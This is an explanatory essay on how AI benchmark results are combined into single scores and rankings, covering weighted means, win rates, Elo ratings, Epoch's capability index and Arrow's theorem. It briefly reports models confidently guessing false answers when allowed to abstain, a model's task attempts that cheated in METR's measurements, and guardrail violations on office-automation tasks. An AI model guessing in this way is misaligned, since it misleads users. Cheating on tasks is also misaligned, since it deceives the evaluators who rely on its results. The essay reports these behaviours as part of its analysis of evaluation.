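# How AI behaviour is reduced to a single score, and how institutions organise around it

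## What a benchmark score reports and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, especially the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and often reduce the results to one number per model. Users usually want several things from a model at once, such as correct answers, candour about what it does not know, safe conduct, a low price and quick replies. Even a very short answer can do well on some of these objectives and badly on others.

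*Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes asking a language model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. They told the model to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", which were all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The answer "03-07" is wrong. It also fails on honesty, because the prompt allowed the model to say it didn't know, and three different dates in three tries are good evidence that it had no date to report. The answer raises little safety concern, unless one thinks a chatbot should not give out private people's birthdays at all. At five characters, it is about as cheap and fast as an answer can be. "I don't know" would be honest, safe and nearly as cheap, but nobody would mark it correct. A model that searched the web might find the true date, but it would cost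 more and take longer, and the privacy concern would be greater because the date would be real.

The most common scoring rule settles these conflicts in favour of guessing. If only right answers earn points, "I don't know" always scores zero, while a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%.

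On accuracy, o4-mini leads by two percentage points, but its rate of wrong answers is 49 points higher. It would fall behind if each wrong answer lost more than 2/49, or about one twenty-fifth, of the credit for a right answer. The two-point lead is also uncertain, because OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are faulty. Faults on that scale cannot explain the 49-point gap in wrong answers.

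### From one question to a rank

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Riemer and Peter (2026) describe one that asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes what happens to each question.

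The evaluator first sends the question to the model through a harness, the software and settings used to run the model. Artificial Analysis sends instructions but no worked examples. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for models that reason at length before answering, unless the developer recommends another value. If the connection fails, the software retries up to 30 times. A second language model then compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

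Next comes the metric, the quantity that measures performance on one objective or task. Here it is the share of questions that the model gets right at the first attempt:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where each s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With n = 1,000, the hummingbird moves accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. HLE-Diamond then enters the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score, which is one number computed from several metrics or benchmarks. The index (version 5.0.1) combines nine evaluations, and HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so the hummingbird is now worth a hundredth of a point. Artificial Analysis sorts the models by this number and publishes the list as a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. A reader of the leaderboard cannot tell whether the top model knew about the tendons, guessed, or admitted ignorance.

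The harness, including its prompt style, can change a score considerably. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran small open models on the same science questions with two common prompt styles. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first style and 72.4% with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Neither style is wrong, so a score is hard to interpret if its harness isn't reported, and scores from different harnesses are hard to compare.

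People read a benchmark score as evidence of something broader than performance on its questions, such as expert knowledge or reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-known benchmark GSM8K as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The score can mislead if the task is a poor test of the ability or the metric is a poor measure of success at the task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose scores measure memorisation because the questions come from a tutorial site in the top models' training data. Bean and 28 other expert reviewers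 examined 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. For the rest, readers have little beyond the benchmark's name to judge what it measures.

Without extra assumptions, a benchmark score supports only fairly narrow claims. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) give sufficient conditions for treating a score as an estimate of performance on new questions of the same kind: the test questions played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Claims about "reasoning" or "progress" need further assumptions, even if the test is larger.

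### Where information drops out

A benchmark score leaves out some objectives entirely. The Intelligence Index gives no weight to price or speed, and it consists mostly of English text. Artificial Analysis reports multilingual performance, visual reasoning and speech separately, along with a Safety Index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Often, though, nobody has tested for what a score omits. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues trace how this happened with GLUE, a set of English tests that its creators presented as a measure of general language understanding. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and awkward formats. The final set had nothing on pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence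 conveys, and no proper treatment of negation.

A different loss occurs inside the average. Two models that each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly have the same accuracy, even if one of them got the easy half and the other got most of the hard ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow a method from educational testing to recover some of this. They model the chance that a model of ability θ gets question j right as

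p = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ its discrimination, that is, how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Questions with low discrimination often turned out to have the wrong reference answer, which plain accuracy counts like any other. The researchers then picked questions to suit each model's level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better than random selection did, with a fiftieth of the questions. They tried this on six open models in the middle of training, so how well it works for finished commercial models is less certain, but it does suggest that the average discards something useful.

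Tests differ in how much accuracy their tasks require, as well as in difficulty. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be fine for sorting irises, while a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better. Averaging the two scores gives a point on either test the same weight.

Composite scores also hide how a model performs on each objective. One component of the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience, contributes two metrics: accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and the absence of hallucination (confident false answers), with a weight of 5%. As an illustration, if we apply those weights to the SimpleQA figures and treat the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate, gpt-5-thinking-mini earns 0.10 × 22 + 0.05 × 74 = 5.9 points, and o4-mini earns 0.10 × 24 + 0.05 × 25 = 3.65. This improves on accuracy alone because it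 ranks the more careful model first. But a model that answered every question, getting 39.3% right and 60.7% wrong, would also earn 5.9. A pharmacist choosing a model to answer customers' questions would care a great deal which of these two models had earned the score. Printing both metrics next to the total would distinguish them, but it would not show how either model performs on an objective that nobody had tested.

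### The argument against relying on one score

Lost information would be a minor matter if people treated the score as a rough guide and moved on. The more serious criticism concerns what they do with it, and it has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour has to meet several objectives, and these do not reduce to one.
2. The score omits some of the objectives, or lets a gain on one make up for a loss on another.
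3. People with power over money, staff and purchases act on the score.
4. Effort therefore moves towards what the score counts, and so, in time, do people's ideas of what a good model is.

If more accurate models were also reliably more honest and safer, one number could stand in for all three objectives, which would count against the claim that they are separate. Correlated benchmark results would not be enough to prove that there is only one objective because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a single general ability and a set of separate but related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations. The SimpleQA figures suggest that the objectives are separate, since the two models have almost the same accuracy but error rates of 26% and 75%. That is one pair of models on one benchmark, so it shows only that models with similar accuracy can differ in honesty, and is little evidence of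 how often they do.

Whether a score omits or trades off objectives is easier to check, because the formula is often public. A score would be a counterexample if it covered everything its users cared about and allowed no offsetting, or if its ranking stayed the same after someone added the missing objectives. The Intelligence Index limits offsetting slightly. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on simulated office software, a task scores zero if the model violates any guardrail, however much of the work it completes. This rule is a gate, a minimum requirement on one objective that a high result on another cannot offset. But the gate applies only within a single task, and the benchmark has a weight of 5%, so a model can still make up for violations with higher scores elsewhere in the index.

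The claim about power and resources needs evidence about decisions, but much of what critics cite is about marketing. Raji and colleagues note that Microsoft in 2021 presented its DeBERTa model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI", and that Baidu cheated on the image benchmark ImageNet to inflate its product claims. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements. These examples show that sellers expect buyers to look at scores, but not whether buyers sign contracts because of them. The claim would fail if most purchasers ran their own trials, or if investors had made up their minds before the ranking appeared.

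The last step is a causal claim, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI argues that accuracy-only leaderboards push developers towards models that guess. Raji and colleagues give an older example from the 1960s, when chess led AI researchers to focus on deep tree search, which suited the game, and to neglect other problems. However, OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which has lower SimpleQA accuracy than the company's older model but makes far fewer errors, so developers can evidently resist this pressure. More systematic counter-evidence would show that untested objectives improve as fast as tested ones, or that developers divide their effort the same way before and after a benchmark becomes prominent. Developers might also work towards a score because customers want what it measures. A change in what people work on does not prove that their values have changed.

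Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people aim at it. Developers who train towards a benchmark, for example, can raise its scores without improving the ability it was built to measure. The four-premise argument does not depend on this effect, because a coding score could remain an excellent measure of coding while a company took people off safety work to raise it.

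### Why people want a score anyway

The basic case for a score is that it lets people compare systems without trusting each other's judgement. Developers have an obvious interest in calling their own models the best, and most buyers cannot settle the matter by reading transcripts. If they all accept a fixed test and a neutral scorer, they can agree on the result even if they agree on little else. Funders had the same problem. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, turned to shared tests in the late 1980s after years of promises it could not check. In a passage that Raji and colleagues quote, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recalled that before it published a common set of face images "there was no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms".

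Biderman and colleagues observe that for some models the only available numbers are those the developer chose to publish. In 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

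People who distrust each other have good reason to want shared questions, hidden answers and an outside scorer. Distrust is a weaker reason to combine everything into one number, since they could just as well agree on five separate results. They would then have to argue about which of the five mattered most. A single ranking avoids that argument because whoever chose the weights has already decided how much each result counts.

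## How several results are combined into one number

Weights are the most visible choice in a composite score, but someone has to pick the tasks, decide how to mark each answer and put the marks on a common scale before weighting and combining the results. Hofmann and colleagues write evaluation as three functions (select, score and aggregate). They treat ordinary accuracy as one setting of these functions, which keeps every question, marks each answer 0 or 1 and takes the mean. The aggregate function, or aggregation rule, turns several results into a composite score or a ranking. Changing this rule can change which model ranks first, even if every answer stays the same.

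Rescaling gets less attention than weighting, though it can matter as much. Most tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index produce a percentage, which needs no conversion. AA-Briefcase, which gives models business projects that run over several simulated weeks, produces a rating like a chess player's. Other language models judge the work, partly against a checklist and partly by comparing two submissions. The rating has no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis converts it with

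x = (rating − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1812 becomes 65.6%. Since AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, another 100 rating points add 5 percentage points on the test and 0.75 points on the index. On HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, a model would need 75 more right answers out of 1,000 to gain as much. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, it would need 150. The company may have good reasons for its range, but the choice works like a second, less visible weight.

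### Weighted means and exchange rates

The most common aggregation rule is the weighted mean:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is a rescaled result, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose two models have these results on three objectives:

| | Coding | Factual accuracy | Refusal of harmful requests | Mean with equal weights | Mean with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
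| Model A | 80 | 60 | 90 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 90 | 70 | 65 | 75.0 | 78.75 |

Equal weights put A first, and doubling the weight on coding relative to the other two puts B first. A little algebra shows where the order flips. B leads by 10 points on coding and 10 on factual accuracy, and trails by 25 on refusals, so its lead in the total is

10w₁ + 10w₂ − 25w₃ = 10 − 35w₃

because the weights add up to 1. B wins if refusals have a weight below 2/7, or about 28.6%, and A wins if they have more. How the rest is split between coding and factual accuracy makes no difference for this pair.

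The weights therefore set exchange rates between objectives. At equal weights, a one-point gain in coding offsets a one-point loss in refusals. With the second set of weights, it offsets a two-point loss, so a developer who gained 5 points on coding could lose 10 on refusals and keep the same score. The rate is also the same whether scores are high or low. Someone might accept a fall in refusals from 95 to 85 in return for better code, but not a fall from 65 to 55, and fixed weights cannot represent that preference.

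One way to set the weights is by how often each capability comes up in the real tasks of a field. Artificial Analysis does this for its profession-specific indexes. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. Frequency is a sensible starting point, but it is a poor measure of how serious a mistake would be. An accountant might rarely face a question about fraud and still need the right answer.

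Equal weights are a choice too, and they depend on how people divide up the tests. BabyLM is a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, with a limit of 10 million words in its smallest track. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, who had entered two models, explain that the total is a plain average of nine metrics. Seven of these measure language tasks and two measure how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. If N is the average of the first group and H the average of the second, the total is

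O = (7N + 2H) / 9

so the human-likeness group gets 22% of the weight. In the September 2026 standings that Yang and colleagues reproduce, an entry called WWM curriculum (N = 52.97, H = 2.71) beats another called RecGPT-10M (N = 52.40, H = 3.46) by 41.80 to 41.53. With equal weight on the two groups, RecGPT-10M would win by 27.93 to 27.84. The entry with the best language average of the ten listed, 53.59, came eighth because its human-likeness average was −3.72.

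Even with identical weights, some tests affect the order more than others. Among those ten entries, scores on Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can follow objects as they move, ranged from 16.59 to 29.40. Scores on GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, ranged only from 36.08 to 40.68, close to the 37.5 expected from random guessing. Each test has a weight of one ninth, so Entity Tracking can separate two entries by up to 1.4 points in the total, and GlobalPIQA by about half a point.

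A more basic limit applies however carefully someone sets the weights. A model is Pareto-optimal if no rival matches it on every objective while beating it on at least one. Models A and B in the table are both Pareto-optimal, and each wins under some weights. But consider three models with results on coding and translation of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45). All three are Pareto-optimal, because each beats either rival on one objective. If coding has weight w, their scores are

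100w, 100(1 − w) and 45.

Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the specialists always scores at least 50, and the third model never wins. On a plot of the two scores, the third model lies below the line joining the two specialists. If it scored (55, 55), it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

A buyer who can use both specialists and send each job to the right one doesn't need the third model, but one who has to install a single model for both jobs might well want it. That buyer could find it by ranking the models by their worst result, which puts the third model first with 45 against 0 for each specialist. Requiring at least 40 on each objective would also select it.

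### Counting wins instead of points

Adding up results assumes that a point means roughly the same thing on every test. One way to avoid this assumption is to use only the order of the models on each test. The mean win rate is the average share of other models that a model beats, taken over all tasks. With M models and T tasks, and no ties, it is

Wᵢ = (1/T) × Σₜ (number of models that i beats on task t) / (M − 1).

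In the two-model example, B wins on coding and factual accuracy, and A wins on refusals. B's mean win rate is 2/3 and A's is 1/3, so B now comes first even with equal weight on all three tasks. However, mean win rate ignores the size of each win. A's 25-point lead on refusals counts the same as B's 10-point lead on coding, and B's refusal score could fall from 65 to 5 without changing its mean win rate. The ranking also depends on which other models are included, so adding a third model can change the order of the first two.

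*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of rule matters by applying voting systems to published leaderboards, with each task as a voter. One system, the Borda rule, gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task, so it produces the same order as the mean win rate. On GLUE, the older set of English tests, the Borda rule and the ordinary average agreed on the winner and on which systems made the top seven. Across all 30 entries, however, their orders had a correlation of only 0.41, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places under some rules. On SuperGLUE, three of the five voting rules chose a different winner from the average. Rofin and colleagues also question whether a strong result on one task should make up for a weak one on another, which the ordinary average always allows.

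Sometimes there are no test scores to start from, only people's preferences between pairs of answers. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry method turns such votes into a rating. It gives each model a strength π and takes the probability that voters prefer model i to model j to be

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

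A model with three times its opponent's strength should win 75% of their votes. Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which gives a model more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Leaderboards usually show the strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where R = 400 log₁₀ π plus a constant, so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

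Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 to every model's rating changes no prediction. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. The method assumes that one number can describe each model's strength, so it cannot represent cycles where voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 lists the ratings for the second week of October in *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the general ranking with 1525, give or take 9, from 4,892 votes. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 27th with 1478. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader to the second model about 53% of the time and to the 27th about 57% of the time, so a gap of 26 places is a fairly modest difference in how often people prefer a model's answers.

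Arena needs no explicit weights because each voter has already combined accuracy, tone, length and everything else into one preference, though nobody records how much each quality counted. The mix of prompts also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on Arena's separate ranking for front-end web development.

### Estimating a hidden ability

Weighted means work best when every model has a score on every test. This is hard to arrange over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and people rarely run the new ones on old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a statistical method for combining incomplete results. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks.

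The method treats capability as something hidden that has to be inferred from scores. It resembles the educational-testing model of Hofmann and colleagues, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In outline, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ)))

where Cᵢ is the model's capability, Dⱼ the benchmark's difficulty and aⱼ the slope of its curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores fit the observed ones as well as possible.

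Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. If an old model has taken tests 1 and 2, and a new model has taken tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them. With many such links, the software can place all the models and tests on one scale, even models that share no test. The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings. It also requires at least four benchmark results per model.

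The raw scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes it with two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Every other value then follows from

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

An index value of 142 corresponds to a pattern of expected benchmark scores and has no meaning on its own. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, has an index value of 141.96. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. In Epoch's method, scores in the steep middle of a benchmark's curve are the most useful for judging which of two models is more capable, while scores near 0% or 100% are of little use.

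This removes the arbitrary weights, but Epoch AI still uses judgement to choose the benchmarks, looking for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A specialised model can get a low value even if it is excellent in its field, and a test on which more capable models did worse would fit a single rising curve badly. Epoch also warns that its values may be too high for models whose developers optimised for particular benchmarks. It uses some scores reported by developers, and adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the risk of selective reporting. Every new result enters the joint estimate, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

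Artificial Analysis uses a similar approach to compare models over time. Its Progress Index places major language models released since November 2022 on one scale and draws on Epoch's method, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

### Choices made before the averaging

All these rules take the results on each test as given, but those results can vary by more than any effect the rules have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would take. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The estimate is lower if attempts that cheated count as failures and higher if they count as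 successes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are rough at best, but anyone compiling a leaderboard with one number per model would still have to pick one of the three.

The harness can make a similar difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it works. The foundation, which runs the benchmark, treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. That score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while 99.9% is more relevant to someone who would use Astra with OpenAI's software, so an average of the two would not suit either purpose.

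A company also has to decide how long a model may reason before it answers. In its announcement of version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at about ten times the cost per task. A buyer who saw the 58 and then ran the model at the lowest setting would be using a configuration that scored 23 points lower than the one the leaderboard ranked.

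The combined score also depends on how each task is marked. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA in September, with partial credit for each task on which it broke no guardrail. Artificial Analysis also reported that it completed all of a task's objectives without breaking a guardrail 41.6% of the time. Partial credit makes sense if a person will finish the job, and the stricter figure makes more sense if nobody will check the work.

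*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reports cases where the top-ranked model depended on who or what did the marking. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts marked the results, but GPT-4o came first when the language model GPT-4o-mini marked them. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when models had the usual single attempt.

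Random error makes many close rankings unreliable. Huang compared all 45 possible pairs of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. He checked whether each lead was at least two percentage points and statistically distinguishable from zero when every code repository counted equally. Only five pairs had a stable winner, and 39 were too close to call. When he adjusted for making 45 comparisons at once, he could not separate any of the pairs. Two of the leading systems had solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the tasks, a difference of two tasks. Huang chose the two-point margin himself, and a buyer with a lot of software to repair might care about a smaller lead.

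### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

The current version of the Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, gives a quarter of its weight to each of four categories. These are the tests, with the leading results from the launch of version 5 in October 2026:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works on long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (rating 1812) |
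| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out tasks across simulated office software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real software to a standard its maintainers would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes jobs through typed computer commands | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
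| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (48 on the test's own index) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

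The total is the weighted mean of these results. For example, Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. With equal weights, their mean is about 26, which matches the published total of 26.0.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, but six models led at least one test. Opus led Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trailed it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. To close a one-point gap, 12.5 percentage points of weight would have to move from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, which is most of FrontierCode's 15% weight. The ranking is therefore less sensitive to that particular change than a one-point lead might suggest. But the totals are rounded, so the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points.

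Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. The first of them brought the top score down to 50, from 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Following the same model from one version to the next gives a better idea of what later revisions did:

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
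| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 (v4.0) | 56 (v4.1) | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 (v4.0) | 55 (v4.1) | −5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (v4.0) | 43 (v4.1) | −11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 (v4.3) | −10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 (v4.3) | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (v4.3) | 57 (v5.0) | +4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42 or more (v4.3) | 32 (v5.0) | −10 or more |

Version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaced two of the tests, dropped another and gave more weight to tasks in which models act over many steps. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost five points and stayed in the same order, while Kimi K2.6 lost more than twice as much. The version 4.0 figures come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a copy of the leaderboard dated 31 May. The first version 4.1 figures come from the June announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

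Scores changed much less in August, when the company updated one test and gave three others a new language model as grader. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point and the top models stayed the same, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The two September revisions replaced several tests with harder ones, and Opus 5's score dropped from 63 to 51 within about a month. Anyone who compared the two scores without checking the version would think the model had become much worse.

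The revisions changed the models' order, though less than their scores, at least near the top. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 on version 4.3. On version 5, Astra scored 57, while Fable 5.1 was outside the top three and so scored at most 55. Lower down, Kimi K2.6 ranked above every DeepSeek and MiniMax model in the May list. By June, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 were both a point ahead of it, though one or both may have joined the index after the May list.

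Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, lost the most in October. The gap between the best of them and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12, even counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files were not yet public. IT之家 attributes this to the larger share of private questions, which rose from 45% to 60% of the index and reduced the effect of scores that developers had inflated by optimising for public tests. That may be part of the reason, but Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which both use public questions. On AutomationBench-AA, which was already private in September, GLM-5.3 had come within about six points of Astra. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, however, so developers may have had little time to optimise for it, which would be consistent with IT之家's explanation. The revision changed the tasks,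 their difficulty, their privacy and their weights all at once, so the totals cannot show how much each change widened the gap.

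## Whether one ranking can represent several objectives

A weighted mean requires someone to decide how much each objective counts, and the mean win rate can reverse the order of two models when a third is added to the leaderboard. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule that works from rankings alone has some drawback of this kind.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating each metric as a voter and each model as a candidate. Accuracy puts the models in one order and speed puts them in another, and the aggregation rule has to turn these orders into an overall ranking. With at least two metrics and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

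1. Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of orders.
2. Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking that does not contradict itself. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. Weak Pareto: if A is ahead of B on every metric, A is above B overall.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on which of them is ahead on each metric, and not on how any other model did.
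5. Non-dictatorship: no single metric settles the order of every pair regardless of the rest.

A ranking method can satisfy the other conditions if it gives up one. Ranking by accuracy alone breaks only non-dictatorship, and listing the models alphabetically, whatever their results, breaks only weak Pareto. The mean win rate breaks independence. Pairwise majority, which puts A above B if A is ahead on more metrics, can fail to produce an ordering.

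A weighted mean avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem because it uses the models' scores as well as their order. As long as the rescaling doesn't depend on other models, the order of models A and B depends only on their own scores, and the ranking is always consistent. But someone has to decide how many points of accuracy a second of waiting is worth. If people already agree on that, Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent them from combining the two objectives into one ranking.

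### Cycles and reversals

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these failures in HELM, an evaluation suite that records several metrics for each model. They used its results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The models are old, but the example is about the rules, which haven't changed. On the subject Formal Logic, three of the models had these results:

| | Accuracy | Time per answer (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
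|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 are compared on accuracy, time and length, where lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three metrics and loses to the other on two, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons.

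Most people would still pick GPT-4, which is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 and worse by less than a tenth of a second and about a sixth of a byte. The cycle appears because majority rule counts a win by a sixth of a byte the same as a win by 25 points.

The researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject contains a cycle if even one trio of models is cyclic, and more than 20 models can form over a thousand trios. The figure therefore shows that cycles are easy to find, but it is little evidence of how often one would affect a particular choice between models.

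Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics avoids cycles and gives the same order as the mean win rate, but adding a model can reverse the order of others. On High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models this way, and Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 and ranked last overall, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind both of those models. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

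*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) illustrates the effect with an artificial example in which the voters are tasks, not metrics. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of nine tasks, but once a third model is included, each has won 10 of its 18 comparisons, so they are tied. Then a fourth model is added that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins out of 27 and model 1 has 16, so model 2 ranks first, although it loses to model 1 on six of the nine tasks.

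This result has some justification, because the newcomer shows that model 1 does very badly on three tasks, which the earlier ranking partly hid. But a different newcomer could have exposed a weakness in model 2 instead, and companies do not release models to make leaderboard comparisons more informative.
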